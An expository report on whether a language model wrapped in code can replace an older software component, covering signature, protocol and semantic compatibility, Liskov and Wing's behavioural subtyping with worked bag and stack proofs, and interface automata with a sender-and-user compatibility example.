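# Interface compatibility and behavioural compatibility of wrapped AI models: what behavioural subtyping and interface automata can certify

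## What is a wrapped model, and at which levels can two components fit together?

A wrapped model is a machine-learned model, now usually a large language model, that the rest of a program can reach only through a layer of ordinary code called the wrapper. The wrapper turns the program's data into a prompt and the model's text reply back into data. Developers write wrappers because a function in conventional software takes arguments of certain types and returns a value of a certain type, whereas a language model takes text and returns text. A wrapped model can replace a set of rules, a database query or an older model without changes to the calling code.

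Whether the new part also does what the old one did is a separate question, which software engineers have worked on since at least the 1990s. Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing's theory of behavioural subtyping gives conditions under which one object may replace another. Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger's interface automata describe the order in which a component sends and receives messages. Other researchers have built adapters for components whose message orders are incompatible.

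### What the code around a model does

Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, examined 100 open-source applications and found that the code around the model constructs prompts, calls the model, and converts the replies to suit the rest of the software. Tzolov (2026), in *Self-Correcting Structured Output in Spring AI 2.0*, describes how Spring AI, a library for Java programs, does this. The developer first declares a type for the answer, such as a record holding an actor's name and a list of films. The library then generates a JSON schema from the type. JSON is a text format for structured data, and a schema lists the fields an object must have and the type of value that goes in each. The library appends the schema to the prompt, sends the prompt to the model and parses the reply into the declared record. Nothing in these steps forces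 the model to follow the schema, so the reply sometimes contains an extra field, omits a required one or surrounds the JSON with prose, and the parser then throws an exception.

A retry loop catches many of these failures. Spring AI can check the reply against the schema and, if it doesn't match, add the specific error to the prompt and call the model again, up to three attempts by default. Models also often put their JSON inside Markdown code fences. Tzolov's fix for this is cruder: a few lines of code that find the fence and discard everything outside it.

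The model's provider can also enforce the shape of a reply as it is generated. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation describes constrained decoding, in which the service compiles the schema into a grammar and samples only text that the grammar allows. A reply can still depart from the schema if the model refuses on safety grounds or if the reply reaches the token limit partway through an object, and a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. The grammar does not cover numerical bounds such as a minimum, so Anthropic's client libraries mostly remove them from the schema, copy them into the field's description as a hint, and in some cases check the reply against them afterwards. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* documentation lists such bounds among the things a schema may contain. A rule like "quantity at least one" may therefore be enforced by the provider's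 sampler or by the wrapper, and the caller cannot easily tell which. OpenAI adds that structured replies "can still contain mistakes", and that a model may invent content to fill the fields when the input is unrelated to the schema.

Many wrappers translate tool calls as well. The model's reply contains a function name and arguments, and the wrapper runs the function and returns the result to the model as new input. Tool calls can also produce structured answers. LangChain, a library for building applications on top of models, uses them for this when a model has no native support for schemas, according to LangChain's *Structured output*.

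All these devices deal with the shape of inputs and outputs. A wrapper that does only this, and never compares a reply with the request that led to it, is a format adapter. It is still a format adapter if it checks replies against a schema, because the check covers only the reply. One of LangChain's repair tools is a clear example. When parsing fails, it sends the malformed text, the format instructions and the error message to a model for correction, but leaves out the original prompt. The model can fix a missing bracket, but it has no access to what the user wanted. A checking wrapper tests each reply against some condition beyond its shape, and may repair, block or refuse the reply.

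The composite is the wrapper and the enclosed model together, as the caller sees them. Its behaviour can change even when nobody has edited the program, because the model inside can change. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine bad practices, including calling a model by a moving alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time.

In this report, an "adapter" (often spelled "adaptor" in the software literature) sits outside the model and leaves its weights unchanged. In machine learning, the word usually means a small module that engineers insert into a network and train while the original weights stay fixed.

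### An ordering service

Suppose a restaurant accepts orders as typed sentences. Its till passes each order to a component, which returns an object with a status and a list of items. The status is `accepted`, `needs_clarification` or `rejected_safety`. If it is `accepted`, the till charges the customer and sends the items to the kitchen without any staff member reading the order first. For years the component was a set of hand-written rules, which the developers now replace with a language model in a wrapper.

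The format of the reply comes from *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026), which tests language models on this job with a menu of seven products. Each item in the list has a product code, a quantity, a size, and anything the customer wants added or removed. Three further fields contain the constraints the customer stated, a question to ask the customer if the order is unclear, and the reasons for the decision. The schema allows no other fields and limits quantities to a range the till can handle.

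### Four levels at which components can fail to fit

Canal, Murillo and Poizat (2006), in *Software Adaptation*, distinguish four levels at which two components may or may not fit together. They were writing about components bought as compiled programs, where the buyer can read the interface but cannot edit the internals. A language model behind a provider's interface is the same kind of black box for nearly everyone who uses it, so the four levels apply to it with little adjustment.

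The lowest level is the signature, which consists of the names of a component's operations and the types of their arguments, results and exceptions. Mismatches at this level are common. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) describes a prompt that specifies a field called `defect` when the model returns `defects`, and a prompt that uses snake_case when the parser expects camelCase. In the ordering service, the model might write `clarificationQuestion` where the till expects `clarification_question`. A renaming rule in the wrapper fixes this.

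The next level is the protocol, the order in which a component sends and receives messages. *Composition and Run-time Adaptation of Mismatching Behavioural Interfaces* (Cámara, Salaün and Canal, 2008) gives a small example. One component sends its login and then its request, but its partner waits for the request before the login. Neither can ever proceed, which is called deadlock. A protocol adapter, a component placed between the two, fixes this by storing the login until the partner is ready for it. The same problem can occur in the restaurant if the model calls a tool to look up today's menu before it answers. The till can't handle tool calls and waits for an order, while the model's side waits for a menu. Unless the wrapper answers the tool call itself, both wait forever.

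Quality of service covers properties such as response time, security, reliability and cost. The old rules answered in a few milliseconds. A model that needs three attempts to satisfy the schema may take many seconds, and a till that times out after two seconds will treat a valid order as a failure. Canal and colleagues also put accuracy on this level, and mention specifications that use means, standard deviations and quantiles. People commonly describe language models by rates, and a rate such as "correct on 95 orders in 100" is a statement about quality of service. The remaining level covers what "correct" means for a single order.

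That level is semantics, what the component actually does. Two components may match in every name, type and message order, yet one may act on a message in a way the other was not designed for. For example, a queue and a stack can both offer an operation that stores an element and one that takes an element out, with the same types and callable in the same order, but the queue returns the element that has waited longest and the stack returns the newest. Canal and colleagues mention turning a queue into a stack as an example of how adaptation, especially automatic adaptation, becomes much less obvious at this level, and they call the need for it "more speculative" than on the levels below.

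Authors sometimes use the same name for different levels. Canal and colleagues use "behavioural" for the order of messages. *Contract Aware Components, 10 years after* (Beugnard, Jézéquel and Plouzeau, 2010) also has four levels, but its "behavioral" level covers what each operation requires and delivers, and its "synchronization" level covers message order. Below, interface compatibility means agreement on signatures and data formats, protocol compatibility means agreement on the order of messages, and behavioural compatibility means agreement on what the results must be.

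### What a component owes its callers

We can judge a result wrong only against a specification, or contract, which states what a component requires of its callers and what it guarantees in return. Contracts are usually written in a form that goes back to the logician and computer scientist Tony Hoare, with a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition must hold before the call. The postcondition is what the component guarantees afterwards, and this guarantee lapses if the caller breaks the precondition.

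For the ordering service, write *u* for the utterance and *r* for the reply. The precondition *P(u)* might require only that *u* is a non-empty text in a language the restaurant serves. The postcondition *Q(u, r)* is longer:

- if the status in *r* is `accepted`, the items are exactly those that *u* asks for, the menu offers all of them with the requested changes, and none conflicts with an allergy or diet stated in *u*;
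- if the status is anything else, the list of items is empty and the status fits the reason for which the order cannot go ahead.

The contract then requires that, for every utterance *u*, if *P(u)* holds, the component returns a reply *r* such that *Q(u, r)* holds. Li scores replies against a standard about this strict, which covers even the size and the special instructions.

The restaurant has to write this contract itself, because the model does not come with one. As Shao and colleagues observe, language models typically lack detailed specifications of their interfaces and behaviour, and for a given input nobody can state in advance whether the model will return a correct answer in a given format. *P* and *Q* describe the place the model is to fill. (Liskov and Wing's theory compares two such descriptions, one for the old component and one for the new.)

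A component that keeps data between calls also needs an invariant, which is a condition that holds whenever no operation is under way. Each operation may rely on the invariant at the start and must restore it by the end. If the service kept a basket open over several messages, a sensible invariant would be that the basket contains only products from the menu.

Preconditions and postconditions describe single calls. For a component that runs indefinitely, computer scientists also distinguish safety and liveness properties, which are requirements on the whole run. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for instance that the service never accepts an order that conflicts with an allergy the customer has stated. If a run violates a safety property, it has done so by some definite moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something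 good eventually happens, for instance that every utterance eventually gets a reply. No finite observation can refute this, since the reply may still come. A service that never answers meets the allergy requirement but fails the reply requirement.

Beugnard and colleagues reproduce some sample contracts from SPEEDS, a European project on embedded systems, which illustrate the difference between liveness and safety. "Every request will be served" is a liveness property. "Input data in1 will never show a negative value" is a safety property, in this case an assumption about the component's environment. The promise to serve a request within 10 milliseconds is also a safety property, although it resembles the first example, because once 10 milliseconds pass without an answer, the violation cannot be undone. Wrappers have to deal with both kinds of property. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues warn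 that a call to a model without a timeout may hang indefinitely, which is a liveness failure that no schema prevents.

### "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries"

This sentence is one of the orders in Li's test set. Li gave it to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model with freely downloadable weights, and had the provider enforce the JSON schema. The model accepted the order. Without the fields that do not matter here, and with the product code spelled out, the reply amounts to this:

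```
{ "status": "accepted",
  "items": [ { "item": "fries", "quantity": 1,
               "additions": ["cheese sauce"] } ] }
```

The reply is valid JSON and conforms to the schema, with a status that is one of the three permitted values. It also follows the protocol, since one request produced one reply. But it fails the postcondition, because the customer has ruled out dairy and the fries would come with cheese sauce. The correct status in Li's answer key is `rejected_safety`. One could argue that `needs_clarification` is better, because a good waiter would ask what the customer meant, but in either case the customer should not be charged. How often models make such mistakes has to be measured, and the rates differ widely between models.

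The old rules and the new composite have the same signature, so the till cannot detect a problem from the form of the reply. The wrapper has also worked exactly as its developers wrote it. What can be safely concluded from its reply?

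## When may one component replace another? Liskov and Wing's behavioural subtyping

The till's problem also arises in programs that contain no model. Suppose a text editor keeps the user's edits in a store, calling `put` after every edit and `get` when the user presses "undo". Undo works if the store is a stack, but with a queue it reverses the oldest stored edit instead of the latest. A compiler accepts either because `put` and `get` have the same signatures in both.

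In *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), Liskov and Wing used stacks and queues to show that compatible signatures are not enough to let one object replace another. In object-oriented programming, an object holds data together with the operations on it (its methods), and a type describes a kind of object. A program that expects objects of one type, the supertype, may also receive objects of a subtype. Many languages check that the subtype's methods have compatible signatures, but that check alone would allow a stack to be a subtype of a queue and a queue to be a subtype of a stack.

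Different functions often have the same signature. In *Specification Matching of Software Components*, Zaremski and Wing found that 31 of the 47 functions in C's mathematics library take one floating-point number and return another. A program that calls the sine function where it needs a square root therefore compiles without an error. Zaremski and Wing distinguish signature matching, which compares types, from specification matching, which compares preconditions and postconditions. Signature matching takes less effort, and they suggest using it first to filter out obvious mismatches.

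### The Subtype Requirement

Liskov and Wing start from what a caller can prove. Write φ(x) for a property of an object x, for example "x never holds more elements than its bound". Their Subtype Requirement then reads, slightly rephrased:

> If S is a subtype of T, and one can prove φ(x) for all objects x of type T, then φ(y) must hold for all objects y of type S.

The proof may use only T's specification. If the specification leaves open which element `get` returns, no caller can prove anything about the choice, and a subtype may return any element. Behavioural subtyping therefore does not protect a caller who relies on the present implementation always returning the oldest element.

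The requirement covers individual calls, which must behave as T's specification describes. It also covers invariants and history properties, which belong to the object itself, whichever program is using it. A history property relates an earlier state to a later one, for instance that a container's capacity never changes.

### The definition

Nobody can check the Subtype Requirement directly, because there are endlessly many properties one might prove. Liskov and Wing therefore give a short list of conditions on the specifications of the supertype and subtype that together guarantee it. In their main example, the supertype is a bounded bag and the subtype is a bounded stack.

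A bag is an unordered collection of integers that may contain the same number twice. Its value has two parts, the elements and a bound on how many there may be. In simplified notation, with a prime for the value after a call, the specification is:

```
bag, with value (elems, bound)
  invariant    |elems| ≤ bound
  constraint   bound never changes
  put(i)       requires  |elems| < bound
               ensures   elems' = elems + {i},  bound' = bound
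  get()        requires  elems is not empty
               ensures   result is in elems,
                         elems' = elems − {result},  bound' = bound
  card()       ensures   result = |elems|
```

The stack keeps its integers in order and has one method more, `swap_top`, which replaces the top element:

```
stack, with value (items, limit)
  invariant    length(items) ≤ limit
  constraint   limit never changes
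  push(i)      requires  length(items) < limit
               ensures   items' = items followed by i,  limit' = limit
  pop()        requires  items is not empty
               ensures   result = last(items),
                         items' = items without its last,  limit' = limit
  swap_top(i)  requires  items is not empty
               ensures   items' = items with i in place of its last,
                         limit' = limit
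  height()     ensures   result = length(items)
```

(Both types also have a method that tests whether two objects are equal.)

The two specifications use different method names and describe different kinds of value, so comparing them requires two translations. A renaming map pairs the methods `push` with `put`, `pop` with `get`, and `height` with `card`. An abstraction function A maps each legal value of the subtype to a legal value of the supertype. Here, A discards the order of the stack's items and keeps its limit as the bag's bound. Several stacks may therefore map to the same bag, as ([3, 5], 4) and ([5, 3], 4) both map to ({3, 5}, 4).

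S is then a subtype of T if its methods satisfy a rule on signatures and if four implications hold. In these, s and s' are the values before and after a call, and s1 and s2 are any earlier and any later value in the same run:

```
invariant rule       inv_S(s)       ⇒  inv_T(A(s))
precondition rule    pre_T(A(s))    ⇒  pre_S(s)
postcondition rule   post_S(s, s')  ⇒  post_T(A(s), A(s'))
constraint rule      con_S(s1, s2)  ⇒  con_T(A(s1), A(s2))
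```

The precondition rule is the only one in which the supertype's condition must imply the subtype's. A caller is written against T alone, so it makes sure that T's precondition holds. The precondition rule guarantees that S's precondition then holds too, and the subtype's method can start. When the method finishes, S's postcondition holds, and the postcondition rule guarantees that T's does too, which is the one the caller relies on. A subtype may therefore require less of its callers and guarantee more to them. Invariants and constraints are also guarantees, so the subtype's must imply the supertype's, as with postconditions.

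The signature rule follows the same logic. Paired methods must take the same number of arguments. The subtype's method must accept every argument that the supertype's method accepts, and may accept others (contravariance). Its results must belong to the supertype method's result type or to a subtype of it (covariance). In the ordering service, a replacement could accept more kinds of text than the old rules did and could never return one of the three statuses, but it could not add a fourth, because the till has no code to handle it.

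Under the last part of the signature rule, the subtype's method may signal only exceptions that the supertype's method lists, because a caller cannot be expected to handle any others. This excludes some replacements that look harmless. For example, Liskov and Wing show a variant of `get` that has no precondition and signals `empty` if the bag has no elements. A caller who respects the original precondition would never see this signal, but the variant still breaks the rule as written because the original `get` lists no exceptions.

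### Pushing onto a stack that the caller takes for a bag

Suppose a caller treats the stack ([3, 5], 4) as a bag and calls `put` to add another 3. Liskov and Wing prove as follows that `push` may stand in for `put`.

For the precondition rule, assume that `put`'s precondition holds for the translated value, so |A(s).elems| < A(s).bound.

1. A moves every item of the stack into the bag and keeps duplicates. Therefore length(s.items) = |A(s).elems|.
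2. A copies the limit, so s.limit = A(s).bound.
3. Replace both sides of the assumption by their equals. The result is length(s.items) < s.limit, which is `push`'s precondition.

For the postcondition rule, assume that after `push`, s'.items is s.items followed by i and the limit is unchanged.

1. If one appends i to a sequence and then translates, the result is the old bag with i added, by the definition of A. Therefore A(s').elems = A(s).elems + {i}.
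2. The limit has not changed and A copies it, so A(s').bound = A(s).bound.
3. Both specifications also state that no other object changes. Together these are `put`'s postcondition.

In the example, the stack becomes ([3, 5, 3], 4), which translates to ({3, 3, 5}, 4). This is the value that `put` would have produced from ({3, 5}, 4).

The other cases are just as short. `pop` returns the last item, which is allowed because `get` may return any element. The stack's invariant implies the bag's because the length of the sequence equals the size of the bag. The stack's constraint implies the bag's because A maps the limit to the bound. Liskov and Wing remark that such proofs are usually obvious and that the abstraction function is typically the only interesting part.

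The bag is not a subtype of the stack, because its `get` may return an element other than the top one. Like the stack, a queue could be a subtype of the bag, because the bag allows elements to be removed in the queue's order. The text editor needed a stack but mistakenly accepted anything with `put` and `get`.

### Why the extra method needs a rule of its own

The proof has not yet covered `swap_top`. The bag has no such method, so the precondition and postcondition rules don't apply to it. A caller who treats the object as a bag will never call `swap_top`, so the method may seem harmless.

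That is true only if nobody else has access to the object. Two variables in a program may refer to the same object, which programmers call aliasing, and one of them may have the type stack. Liskov and Wing also considered a larger case, a database of objects shared by many users. One user creates a directory of bags. Later, another user adds a stack to it and keeps calling stack methods on that stack. The first user sees the effects and should be able to understand them from the specification of bags alone.

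The constraint rule addresses this. Every method of the stack, including `swap_top`, must respect the stack's constraint that the limit never changes, and this constraint implies the bag's. `swap_top` changes only the contents, so the definition allows it. By contrast, a "dynamic bag" has an extra method, `change_bound(n)`, which sets a new bound provided that n is at least the number of elements present. All the old methods behave as before, and the invariant still holds. But a user who once saw ten elements in a bag may infer that its bound is at least ten, and so that `put` is safe whenever `card` returns less than ten. `change_bound` makes this inference false. Only the constraint rule excludes the dynamic bag.

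The bag's specification has to state the constraint that the bound never changes, even though none of the bag's methods changes it. *Behavioral Subtyping Using Invariants and Constraints* (Liskov and Wing, 1999) explains that callers may not infer the constraint from the methods, because the inference must cover every method that can change the object, and a later subtype may add another. Callers may therefore use only the history properties stated in the supertype's specification and those that follow from them. For example, if the specification of a set that only grows guarantees only that its size never falls, a user cannot conclude that an element, once inserted, will stay.

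The 1994 paper has an alternative definition that also lets callers keep the argument. The subtype's designer explains each extra method with a program instead of writing a constraint. The program uses only the supertype's methods and has the same effect on the translated value. For `swap_top(i)`, the program is `pop()` followed by `push(i)`. Liskov and Wing call this assignment of programs an extension map. If every extra method has such an explanation, anything other users do to the object could also have been done by calling the supertype's methods.

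The extension map needs a stricter rule, under which the subtype and supertype methods must have equal preconditions. For example, if the `move` method of an on-screen window requires a vector pointing up and to the right, a user can prove that the window only travels northeast. A subtype whose `move` accepts any vector has a weaker precondition, which the constraint version permits, but its windows can travel southwest. Liskov and Wing prefer the constraint version because constraints make explicit whether northeast-only movement is guaranteed or incidental, and their 1999 revision presents only that version.

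### What a proof of subtyping covers

The definition preserves safety properties. Liskov and Wing deliberately leave out liveness properties, such as that the size of a bag will eventually reach its bound. They also assume that the steps of different users' programs do not overlap, so the object is in a settled state at each call. The definition describes objects by how they respond to calls, so it does not cover the order in which a component sends messages of its own.

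More important for any practical use, the definition compares two specifications. No code appears in it. Wing (1997), in *Subtyping for Distributed Object Stores*, says plainly that subtyping relates specifications, "not implementations". A programmer who wants to replace a bag by a particular piece of stack code has to establish two things:

- the stack's specification is related to the bag's by the rules above;
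- the code meets the stack's specification.

The stack example contains only the first of these. The subtype proof would still hold if the stack's `push` silently dropped every hundredth element, because the proof does not involve the code.

Wing also describes how a correct relation between types can fail to help. TOM was a server at Carnegie Mellon University that stored data types and converted documents between formats. Its designer, John Ockerbloom, decided that objects in TOM could never change, so history properties held trivially and the subtype proofs were easy. But users reached the objects through file names and web addresses, and anybody who edited a file changed what its name referred to, so from the user's side the objects did change, and TOM could not control this. The same thing happens when a provider points a model alias at a newer version.

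### The "Liskov substitution principle"

Many programmers know the idea in a looser form. Wayne's *A better explanation of the Liskov Substitution Principle* traces the name to Robert Martin, who said that a function written for a base class must also work on objects of derived classes "without knowing it". (A class is a type together with its code, and a derived class extends a base class.) For example, if a program has a function that makes a bird fly to a place, penguins cannot be a subtype of birds, because penguins cannot fly.

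Martin's principle is easy to remember but hard to apply, because it doesn't define what it means for a function to work. The 1994 requirement defines this as what one can prove from the supertype's specification. Teachers often reduce the principle further, to the rules for preconditions and postconditions, or even to the rules for argument and result types that a compiler can check.

Wayne has a counter that shows what such a reduction misses. The counter starts at 0 with a limit of 10 and wraps round, so adding 6 twice gives 2. A derived class also raises the limit by the amount added. Its signatures and preconditions are the same, and its value always stays below its limit, as the invariant demands. But now the counter never wraps. After two additions of 6 the limit is 22 and the value is 12. The rule it breaks is the one about history, since the limit of the original counter never changes.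 (In this small case a postcondition that fixes the limit would catch the fault too, as Wayne notes.)

Wayne prefers a formulation by Elisa Baniassad and Alexander Summers, who teach students that a subclass must pass all of its superclass's black-box tests, which use only the public methods. One test can call several methods in a row, so it can catch violations of the history constraint without a separate rule. But a finite set of tests cannot establish that a subtype is correct, because it may omit a test that the subtype would fail. Tests can also reject a correct subtype if they check incidental behaviour of the current implementation, such as a bag returning its oldest element.

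### Reasoning from the supertype's specification

The rules for preconditions and postconditions are older than Liskov and Wing's definition. Liskov and Wing describe similar rules in work by Bertrand Meyer (1988) and Pierre America (1990, 1991), and say that their own is closest to America's. They added the treatment of extra methods and history properties. Under the earlier rules, a set that allows deletions could be a subtype of a set that only grows.

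Zaremski and Wing later found that the postcondition rule was slightly too demanding. They put a bag and a stack much like those above through the Larch Prover, a program that helps people construct formal proofs. With the rule as stated in 1994, they could not prove that removing the top of a stack is a case of removing an element from a bag. The obstacle was the empty stack, for which "the last item" has no meaning. The rule asks for an implication between postconditions in every case, including cases that the precondition excludes. Zaremski and Wing therefore added the subtype's precondition as an assumption:

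```
pre_S and post_S  ⇒  post_T
```

With this guard the proof succeeded, though it needed an extra lemma and some guidance from the user. Their experience with the prover gives a fair idea of how much work such proofs take. Of eleven basic matches between small functions on stacks and queues, the prover proved four without help, three after hints about the method of proof, and four only after someone supplied further lemmas. A match may still hold when the prover finds no proof.

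Leavens and Naumann (2015), in *Behavioral Subtyping, Specification Inheritance, And Modular Reasoning*, used a theorem about a small Java-like language to answer whether behavioural subtyping is more than callers need, or less. The theorem concerns a way of checking programs that they call supertype abstraction. Whoever verifies a call uses the specification of the type declared in the program text, and ignores which subtype the object will belong to when the program runs. This makes verification practical, because adding a subtype does not force anyone to recheck old code.

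Leavens and Naumann, in *An Illustrated Guide to the Model Theory of Supertype Abstraction*, give an example with sets of integers. The specification of `pick` requires that the set is not empty and ensures that the result belongs to the set. One subtype stores an interval and always picks its lower end, while another steps through the interval. For the interval from 5 to 7, the first call returns 5 with the first subtype and 6 with the second. Supertype abstraction lets a caller conclude that the result lies in the interval, which is true for both subtypes and for any that a programmer adds later, but not that the result is 5, because that conclusion relies on knowledge of one subtype.

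The theorem depends on refinement. One specification refines another if every implementation that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. In the simplest case, this means that the supertype's precondition implies the subtype's, and that the subtype's postcondition implies the supertype's whenever the supertype's precondition held before the call. On this account, the variant of `get` that signals `empty` is acceptable after all, because it signals nothing as long as the caller respects the old precondition. A program has behavioural subtyping if, for every method, each class's specification refines those of all its supertypes.

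Leavens and Naumann proved that, provided some implementation can satisfy the specifications, behavioural subtyping holds exactly when every conclusion reached by supertype abstraction is true of the running program. Behavioural subtyping is therefore sufficient to protect callers who reason from the old specification. It is also necessary, so no weaker condition on the specifications would protect all callers. If one subtype's specification fails to refine its supertype's, the reasoning leads to a false conclusion for some calling code and some correct implementation of the specifications. The result applies to method specifications in sequential programs, which do one thing at a time. It does not extend to the concurrently shared objects for which Liskov and Wing designed their constraints.

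A language can enforce refinement instead of checking for it. JML is a notation for writing specifications into Java programs as comments. According to JML's *Specification Inheritance*, a method that overrides others must obey all their specifications, so every subtype is a behavioural subtype. But inherited specifications can be impossible to satisfy together, which explains the proviso in the theorem. Leavens and Naumann combine a specification requiring `pick` to return the lower end of an interval with one requiring it to return the upper end. The combination refines both, but no code can satisfy it for an interval whose ends differ.

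### Is the relation too strict?

Liskov and Wing themselves worried that their requirement, which is very strong, might exclude useful subtypes. Some of the results are counterintuitive. A bag that holds at most 20 elements is not a subtype of a bag with room for 2³², because a caller may add a twenty-first element to the large bag but not to the small one. Similarly, 32-bit integers are not a subtype of 64-bit integers, because some additions overflow in the smaller type and succeed in the larger. 64-bit integers are not a subtype of 32-bit integers either, because those additions do not overflow when the 32-bit specification requires them to. A mutable array is not a subtype of an immutable sequence.

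Even equality complicates subtyping. The triples (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are equal when compared as pairs, ignoring the third number, but different when compared as triples. If triples are to be a subtype of pairs, they need two equality methods, one that compares the first two numbers and one that compares all three.

Liskov and Wing reply that in each case the programmer has picked the wrong supertype. The small bag and the large bag can both be subtypes of a bag whose specification leaves the bound open. Integers of all sizes can be subtypes of a general integer type that nobody implements and that only defines what they have in common. If some elephants are grey, some white and some blue, the specification of elephants should give the colour as one of those three.

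The reply is right, but it requires whoever writes the supertype to foresee the variants, and callers can conclude less from a looser specification. Code written for a bag of unknown bound has to be ready for a full bag, whereas code written for the large bag could run for a very long time before it had to handle one. I don't think this is a defect of the definition, since a caller who might receive a small bag needs to be ready for a full one anyway.

 

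Part of the strictness also comes from Liskov and Wing's assumption that several users share an object. Krishna Dhara and Gary Leavens, whose work they discuss, rule out aliasing between objects of related types. They can then accept changeable pairs as a subtype of unchangeable ones, because nobody who relies on a pair staying the same will see it change. If a component has only one caller, the constraint rule may be stricter than that caller needs.

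Conversely, an implementation can satisfy a weak specification even though hardly anyone would call it correct. In Leavens and Naumann's example, the class that stores a set as an interval has to implement `add`. If the set is the interval from 5 to 7 and a caller adds 10, the class moves the upper end to 10, so the set now also contains 8 and 9. This satisfies the specification of `add`, which requires only that the new element is in the set afterwards and that the set has not shrunk.

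## When do two components agree on the order of messages? Interface automata

Liskov and Wing's rules describe an object that waits for calls and answers them. Many components also send messages without being called first, and a message with the right name and content can still arrive when the receiver isn't ready for it. In 2001 de Alfaro and Henzinger introduced interface automata, which describe the order of messages in a form that a program can check.

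### Inputs that a component may refuse

An interface automaton has a set of states, at least one starting state, and transitions between states, each labelled with an action. In the 2004 lecture *Interface-based Design 3*, Henzinger sorts the actions into three disjoint sets: inputs, which come from outside; outputs, which the component sends; and internal actions, which nobody outside can observe. Below, `?` marks an input, `!` an output and `;` an internal action.

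A state does not need a transition for every input. One example in Henzinger's *Interface-based Design 2* is a file that accepts `open`, then accepts `read` or `close`, and returns `data` after each `read`. While the file is open, it has no transition for another `open`. A type checker would pass a client that opens the file twice in a row, because the client uses only existing operations with the right types, but the two automata are incompatible.

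*Interface Input/Output Automata* (Larsen, Nyman and Wasowski, 2006) explains that an automaton with no transition for an input in some state effectively assumes that no compatible environment will send that input then. This assumption is much like a precondition, but it restricts when a message may arrive instead of which values it may contain. The output transitions are the guarantees, since the component will send only the messages they allow.

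I/O automata, an older formalism by Nancy Lynch, have the same ingredients as interface automata but must accept every input in every state, so no message is ever unexpected and there is no compatibility to check. According to Chakrabarti, de Alfaro and colleagues (2002), in *Synchronous and Bidirectional Component Interfaces*, designers must therefore specify outputs even for inputs that they know cannot occur in the actual design. For example, the designer of the file would have to invent a reaction to the second `open`. Process algebras, another family of formalisms, let the sender wait until the receiver is ready, and deadlocks are found in a later check. With interface automata, compatibility is checked first, and incompatible components cannot be composed.

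### A sender that tries twice

The standard example in this literature has a sender that accepts a message from its user and transmits it over a network. If the network returns a negative acknowledgement (`nack`), the sender tries once more. After a second `nack`, it reports failure. The user submits a message and waits for `ok`. The user's signature includes the input `fail`, but the user does not accept that input in any state.

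```
sender                        user
0 -- msg?  --> 1              A -- msg! --> B
1 -- send! --> 2              B -- ok?  --> A
2 -- ack?  --> 5
2 -- nack? --> 3
3 -- send! --> 4
4 -- ack?  --> 5
4 -- nack? --> 6
5 -- ok!   --> 0
6 -- fail! --> 0
```

The signatures fit: every output of the user is an input of the sender, and the sender's `ok` and `fail` are both inputs of the user. To find out whether the protocols fit as well, Henzinger, in *Interface-based Design 4*, uses a procedure with four steps:

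1. Build the product of the two automata.
2. Mark the error states.
3. Mark every state from which an output or an internal action leads to a marked state, and repeat until there are no more to mark.
4. If the starting state is marked, the two are incompatible. Otherwise, remove the marked states, and the rest is the interface of the pair.

A state of the product is a pair of states, one from each automaton. The two components take shared actions together, and these become internal, because one side's output has met the other side's input. Each component takes its other actions alone. Of the 14 possible pairs, the product can reach seven:

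```
(0,A) -- msg;  --> (1,B)
(1,B) -- send! --> (2,B)
(2,B) -- ack?  --> (5,B)
(2,B) -- nack? --> (3,B)
(3,B) -- send! --> (4,B)
(4,B) -- ack?  --> (5,B)
(4,B) -- nack? --> (6,B)     error
(5,B) -- ok;   --> (0,A)
```

A pair is an error state if one component can send a shared action that the other does not accept. In (6,B) the sender can output `fail` while the user accepts only `ok`, so step 2 marks (6,B). Step 3 then marks any state from which an output or internal action leads to a marked state. The only transition into (6,B) is the input `nack` from (4,B), and the network controls whether that is sent, so (4,B) remains unmarked. If the sender first logged the failure as an internal action, the error would occur one step later, and step 3 would also mark the state before the log entry but still leave (4,B) unmarked.

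Once (6,B) is removed, the composite in state (4,B) accepts `ack` but no longer `nack`. The pair therefore works with any network that never refuses the same message twice. Neither original interface contained this condition, since the sender can handle two refusals and the user has no `nack` action. It appears only when the procedure traces the user's inability to accept `fail` back through the sender to the network.

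Larsen and colleagues' 2006 paper also describes a partner that answers every message with `fail`. Its signature fits the user equally well, but with this partner the user's `msg` leads directly to the error state. Once the two are joined, `msg` is an internal action, so step 3 marks the starting state and the pair is incompatible.

The same problem can arise with the restaurant's till. Suppose the till's interface lists `lookup` among its inputs but never accepts it, and the model's side sends `lookup` after receiving an order. Both the order and the lookup are internal to the pair, so the marking again reaches the starting state. If `lookup` is missing from the till's signature, it instead becomes an output of the pair, and the two are compatible provided that something else, such as a menu server, accepts the request.

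### Who controls which move

Step 3 follows outputs and internal actions but not inputs, because different parties choose them. The procedure in effect solves a game between the environment, which chooses the inputs, and the pair of components, which chooses the outputs and internal actions. The environment wins if play never reaches an error state. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the definition as quantifying inputs existentially and outputs universally, which means that two components are compatible if *some* choice of inputs avoids all errors for *every* choice of outputs. The marked states are those from which the environment cannot win, and the interface that remains describes the environment's least restrictive winning strategy.

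Such a strategy may have to look ahead. In a clocked-hardware example by Chakrabarti and colleagues, a two-bit counter controls an adder. The counter counts down from 3 towards 0 unless it receives a reset, and the adder requires that the counter never output 0. If the counter is at 1 and the reset signal is off, the next value will inevitably be 0. The environment must therefore choose, while the counter is at 2, to have the reset signal on when the counter reaches 1. The composite's interface includes this earlier requirement, although the adder's own interface only rules out the 0.

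The definition is called optimistic because two components count as compatible if they can work together in at least one environment. This suits engineers who join two parts of a system before the rest exists. But the composite then depends on the assumption that the network never refuses a message twice, and someone has to check this against the real network later. If nobody does, the first message that the network refuses twice will produce a failure report that the user cannot handle.

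In a rival, pessimistic approach, which began with Sebastian Bauer and colleagues, two components are incompatible if any sequence of actions leads to an error, even if it includes inputs that the environment could have withheld. Under this definition the sender and its user are incompatible. Lüttgen and Vogler (2013), in *Richer Interface Automata with Optimistic and Pessimistic Compatibility*, develop both versions and find the intuition behind the pessimistic one weak, because it treats a missing input differently from an input that leads to an error, although in both cases an error occurs exactly when the environment sends that input. For example, if the sender's designer deletes the transition for the second `nack`, the pair passes the pessimistic test, even though the network has not changed.

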